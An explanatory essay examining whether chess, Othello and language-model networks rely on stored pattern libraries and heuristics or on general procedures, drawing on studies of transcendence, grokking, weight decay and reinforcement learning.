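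But a network that chooses a move in a single pass can also take only a few steps in a row. Leela's network has 15 layers, so it can't work through a million positions one after another. A more careful premise would be that chess has no short solution *that takes only a few steps in a row*. As far as anyone knows, that is true, and it gives some reason to expect such a network to store a lot of knowledge. That reason is weaker when a program adds search to the network or when a language model writes out its working.

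*Pattern Recognition and Selective Search* compares AlphaZero with human chess experts and finds that both rely mainly on pattern recognition and selective search, although AlphaZero started with only the rules. If two such different learners arrive at the same combination, that combination may suit chess. However, AlphaZero's designers built it with a network to propose moves and a search to explore them, so part of the resemblance comes from the design.

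A task with a known short solution gives a better test. In the board game Othello, a player places a disc so that it encloses a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Applying that rule move by move gives the position after any game. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell (2025) describes OthelloGPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on 20 million simulated games. Given a list of moves, it learned to name a legal next move almost without error. Neel Nanda and colleagues later used simple probes to read the board position from the network's activations with 99.5% accuracy. When they changed those activations, the predicted moves changed to match.

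In 2024, students in a training programme that Nanda ran examined how the network works out the board and found many local rules. One unit responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it assigns B4, C4 and D4 to the same player. Another treats B4 as empty if nobody played there before A4, which is wrong if somebody played there afterwards. The rules sometimes contradict each other, but together they almost always give the right board. Mitchell notes that, as far as she knew, nobody had peer-reviewed their report.

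So a network can use a bag of heuristics for a task that a short procedure solves completely. This would be stronger evidence against the task argument if the network could have run the procedure. But OthelloGPT has eight layers, and replaying a 50-move game one move at a time takes 50 steps. It may have learned many local rules because the procedure takes too many steps in a row.

The argument is strongest for vocabulary, which any system that uses a language has to store.

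### Do networks copy the library from people?

1. The games and texts in the training data come from people who rely on pattern libraries.
2. To predict what people write or play, a network has to rebuild whatever produced it.
3. So a network trained on human data rebuilds those libraries.

The second premise is too strong, because different mechanisms can produce the same output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the same sum as a person who adds in columns, but it uses a different method.

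The model often could not copy the human process, even if copying were the easiest solution. An author may spend a week on the next line of a proof, or take the next number in a report from a calculator, but the model has to predict each word fragment in a single pass. It might therefore learn heuristics where the author used a procedure, the reverse of what the argument assumes.

The first premise also leaves out much of what people write. Textbooks explain column multiplication step by step, and programs and proofs consist largely of explicit general steps. A model that learned to predict all this text perfectly would have had many chances to learn procedures as well as patterns.

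### A chess model stronger than its sources

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether imitation limits a model to the level of the people it imitates. They took about a billion games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained three models, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively in Glicko-2, a rating system related to Elo. Each model had 50 million weights and read the games as text, one character at a time. It was not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

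Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating.

The improvement depended on a setting called *temperature* (*τ*), which sharpens or flattens the probabilities a model gives to its options. In its usual form,

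new probability of option *i* = *p*ᵢ^(1/*τ*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*τ*)

where the sum covers all the options. At *τ* = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As *τ* approaches zero, the model almost always picks the likeliest option.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% split evenly among six bad moves. A model that copies them exactly plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of *τ* = 0.5, it plays the best move 0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²), or 73%, of the time, and at *τ* = 0.25, 98%. A low temperature works like a vote among the players that the most popular move wins, so it helps only if they make different mistakes. If the 60% had all chosen the same bad move, a low temperature would make the model choose it almost every time.

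Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this setting, a model at *τ* = 1 can never beat its best source, because its average result is the average of the sources' results. Their strong results came at a temperature of *τ* = 0.001, where the weakest-trained model chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, compared with 23% at *τ* = 1. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. The vote seems to help mainly by preventing occasional blunders.

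They suggest that the third model failed to improve because stronger players resemble each other more. In positions that came up often, the range of moves players chose narrowed as ratings rose to 1500. A player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player who makes random errors, while a 1500 player's own errors are more systematic.

These results undermine the idea that a network faithfully reproduces its sources' libraries, including all their mistakes. They are much weaker evidence against the network having any library, since patterns that most players share would survive the vote. After about move 15, hardly any position occurs twice in the data, so there are rarely multiple moves to vote on for the exact same board. The model must be treating different positions as alike, which it could do through shared patterns or something more general. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is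 not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied other ways of combining sources. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each believed some true claims and some false ones. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on what these experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model still answered over 80% of the questions correctly. For any question, about 20 experts give the right answer and the wrong answers vary, so the right answer is usually the most common.

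Independent errors are unusual, because laymen tend to share misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues found that a model can still do well if experts write mostly about what they know, as lawyers write more about law than other people do. The model can then contain more knowledge than any single source. It could also combine facts from two experts to answer a question neither expert could answer alone. The researchers argue that such combining is likely when learning favours simple solutions, since storing separate facts is simpler than storing every combination.

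If this happens in ordinary language models, the number of patterns a human expert stores is a poor guide to the number a model stores. A model that has learned from lawyers, doctors and chess players may store far more facts than any one of them, but need fewer patterns per question because it can combine patterns.

### Heuristics without human data

Networks also develop heuristics when people supply no examples. Leela learned from games against itself, yet Sandmann and colleagues found that it had a preference for safe moves strong enough to override a winning sacrifice. OthelloGPT learned from simulated games made up of legal moves chosen without any strategy. Li's group also tried training on games between human players, but the network learned which moves are legal less well from those.

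AlphaZero learned even its openings from self-play. The Decoder reports that it first learned what the pieces are worth, then picked up a lot of basic opening knowledge in a short period, and refined it long afterwards. Its openings can't have been copied from people, though people had already found many of the same moves.

These cases show that human data aren't the only source of heuristics in networks, but human data can still make a difference. A network trained on human games may store human habits that a self-taught network would never acquire, and a language model gets its vocabulary from people. Human data may affect which patterns a network stores more than whether it relies on patterns at all.

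### Do brains and networks learn alike?

1. Brains build skills gradually, by keeping whatever partial rules reduce their errors.
2. Training does the same to an artificial network.
3. This kind of learning usually produces many partial rules instead of one general procedure.
4. So human skill and network skill are both pattern-heavy, for the same reason.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) make the fullest case for a view like this in *Direct-fit to nature*. They argue that brains and artificial networks both adjust an enormous number of connections to fit an enormous number of examples, without discovering the rules behind the examples. The human brain has over 100 trillion such connections.

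Hasson and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling new cases. Suppose a learner sees many points on the curve *y* = *x*² for *x* between 0 and 10. If the learner has found the formula, it can calculate *y* at *x* = 50. If it has only fitted a smooth line through the points, it will do well at 3.14, which lies between two familiar cases, but may be badly wrong at 50. They think that brains and networks mostly rely on the second method, and that it works because experience includes such a wide range of cases.

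Hasson and colleagues' main example is a face-recognition network with 140 million weights. It trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, and could then tell apart people it had never seen. They say that if its training left out East Asian faces, it would recognise them worse, much as people are worse with faces from groups they rarely meet. Because a person knows only about 5,000 faces, Hasson and colleagues predict that a network trained on that many would perform more like a human. The comparison with people fits face recognition well, but they concede that current models of this kind fall short on some high-level tasks. Those are the tasks where a person is most likely to use a procedure.

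The University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’* describes a study of how people and GPT-J turn adjectives into nouns, as "polite" becomes "politeness" and "scarce" becomes "scarcity". With unfamiliar adjectives, the model's choices depended on analogies to stored examples more than on a grammatical rule, much as people's did. But Neuroscience News' *AI LLMs Learn Like Us, But Without Abstract Thought* reports from the same study that people merge their encounters with a word into an abstract entry, which the model did not do. People and the model can therefore give similar answers while storing different things.

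*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the training of language models to a theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and corrects its mistakes. Even if that theory is right, it shows only that brains and language models both correct their predictions. A general model of the world and a large bag of heuristics could both make good predictions.

The first premise is also doubtful for human practice. In Logan's instance theory, a person stores each answer just by paying attention to it, whether or not that reduces error.

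Mitchell guesses that people cannot learn as many specific rules as a large network can, and that limited working memory, speed and energy force them to form abstractions instead. Storage space seems unlikely to be the main limit, since the brain has far more connections than GPT-J has weights. Time is a more plausible limit. Ruoss and colleagues trained their largest chess network on 15.3 billion evaluations. A person who spent 8 seconds on each, the usual estimate for learning a chunk, would need about 3,900 years without sleep. If Mitchell is right, studying experts would lead us to underestimate how much networks rely on specific rules.

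### From memory to rule

When adults practise alphabet arithmetic, they start by counting and end up remembering the answers. Small networks sometimes do the reverse, memorising answers first and finding a general solution later. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on part of a table of sums and similar operations, and tested them on the rest. In one case, the network got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps, but did no better than guessing on the others until about 100,000 steps. By a million steps it could solve those too. This delayed generalisation became known as *grokking*.

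Nanda and colleagues looked inside a network as this happened. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums in addition that wraps round at 113. The network first memorised these sums. It then gradually built the method of adding by rotation while its scores on new sums were still poor, and afterwards the memorised answers faded.

Training of this kind usually includes *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the data keep pushing it back up. Large weights therefore have a cost. Suppose memorising one sum costs *c* and a general rule costs *R*, however many sums it covers. For *n* training sums, the rule is cheaper when

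*n* × *c* > *R*, or *n* > *R*/*c*

If the rule takes as many of the network's resources as 1,000 memorised sums, switching to it saves nothing with 500 examples but reduces the resources needed by three-quarters with 4,000. The network memorises first because training finds that solution more quickly.

The same reasoning suggests why people go the other way, from rules to stored answers. Each step of a calculation takes a person time, so recalling the answer is faster. A network's single pass takes the same time whether its weights hold a table or a rule, so training doesn't reward speed, but weight decay does favor solutions with smaller weights. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of findings, neither of which was designed to test it. People also usually start with a rule they were taught, while these networks had to work it out from examples.

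Grokking shows that gradual error correction can produce a compact procedure, so the third premise does not always hold. It is less clear what happens in large language models, which learn addition alongside thousands of other things, and from text rather than a tidy table that they see over and over. Pythia-6.9B used much the same arithmetic heuristics from early in training to the end. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes larger training steps and stronger pressure towards simple solutions to try to make large networks grok, but presents the idea as speculation.

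*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026, treats grokking as a sign of what deep learning does generally. It hypothesizes that training searches for simple algorithms, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. At the other extreme, *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* proposes that everything a network does can be usefully described in terms of heuristics, with perhaps 1,000 to a million of them used in a single pass. Its evidence comes from studies of networks, not human expertise. It also acknowledges that some versions of the idea are unfalsifiable, since a large enough bag of heuristics can imitate any computation.

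The two views overlap more than their titles suggest. A computer consists entirely of logic gates, each of which follows a simple local rule, and it can still run column multiplication. Similarly, a network made entirely of heuristics could carry out a general procedure. The views differ on whether networks usually do this.

### What reinforcement learning could change

Training by imitation penalises a model for departing from its training text, even when the departure would be better. Companies usually follow it with reinforcement learning, which could change how much a model relies on patterns without giving it new ones.

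One common form of training maximises the reward but also penalises the model for drifting too far from where it started. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability of answer *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

where *r* is the reward and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives the right answer 10% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 9. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0 and *β* is 0.2, training multiplies the odds by exp(5), or about 148. The model is now right 94% of the time, though it could already produce every answer it gives. Lowering the temperature would not have had this effect if some wrong answer had been more common than the right one.

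*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* similarly guesses that training on human feedback needs few examples because it mostly changes how existing heuristics combine. According to a footnote, new heuristics may also be easy to learn by that stage. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could already solve the problems it got right afterward, which fits the first explanation.

The formula also implies that an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. In practice, very unlikely answers rarely get reinforced either. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts will include a success only 0.6% of the time, so there is usually nothing to reward. Training can get around this by starting with easier problems, because learning to solve them makes the model more likely to solve the next ones. AlphaZero began with random weights and became superhuman,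 so reinforcement can build new skills, at least when a search improves on the network's own choices and the network can play as many games as it needs.

A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on the method used to reach them. A perfect procedure would raise the average reward by one percentage point if heuristics already solve 99% of the training problems, and by 40 points if they solve 60%. Varied problems that shortcuts can't solve should therefore encourage procedures more than a larger number of familiar problems would. Rohin Shah, a researcher quoted in the same post, wrote that systems trained by reinforcement look like "a grab bag of heuristics". He expected the heuristics to become more general as systems improved, but not to turn into a neat combination of goals, world model and search.

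Reinforcement can also encourage a language model to write out more steps when that leads to more correct answers. Writing out steps relaxes the limit on how many the model can take in a row, and that limit was the best reason to expect a library from the task alone. The model may then need fewer stored answers.

### What each argument predicts

The three arguments lead to different expectations, though these are again inferences, not published predictions. Suppose two networks have the same design, but one learns from human games and the other from self-play. If patterns come from imitation, the first network should rely on them more and share more of them with people. If they come from the task or from how networks learn, both networks should rely on them to a similar degree.

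Lomasov and colleagues report that their probes detected human chess concepts with about 80 to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a network, but only 50 to 65% by layer 15, close to where it chooses a move. A network that chose moves by human patterns would presumably keep them accessible until the end. But this network was trained to imitate Stockfish's evaluations, which did little to favor human patterns. A network trained to predict human moves would be a fairer test.

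Counting features is useful mainly when the task grows. On a larger Othello board, a library needs new entries for the added squares, while the written rule stays the same length. A network that applies one procedure to all squares at once would also need more units, but the new units should be copies of the existing ones. Many different rules for similar squares would suggest a library or a bag of heuristics.

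Rearranged cases should also distinguish between the arguments. A general procedure would find the best move equally well in a chess position and in its left-to-right mirror image. A network that depends on exact locations would do worse on the mirrored board, just as human players were worse at recalling mirrored positions. A network that has copied human habits should also make human mistakes, such as preferring popular first moves in Chess960 over better ones. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes a system that learned a video game with a paddle, a ball and bricks, apparently by relying on patterns of pixels specific to the original version. Failures caused by relying on such patterns would fit the learning argument, because they come from the limits of the training data and not from human habits.

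The last prediction concerns removing parts of a network at random. Suppose a library has one entry per problem, a bag of heuristics has five per problem and needs any three of them, and a procedure has ten steps that every problem needs. If a fraction *f* of the parts is missing, the library still solves 1 − *f* of the problems and the procedure solves (1 − *f*)^10 of them.

| Parts removed | Library | Bag of heuristics | Procedure |
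|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% | 84% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |

Real networks will not follow these curves exactly. For example, a procedure with spare copies of each step would survive light damage as well as a bag of heuristics does. Checking whether unrelated problems fail together would help tell the two apart, because such failures would point to a shared step.
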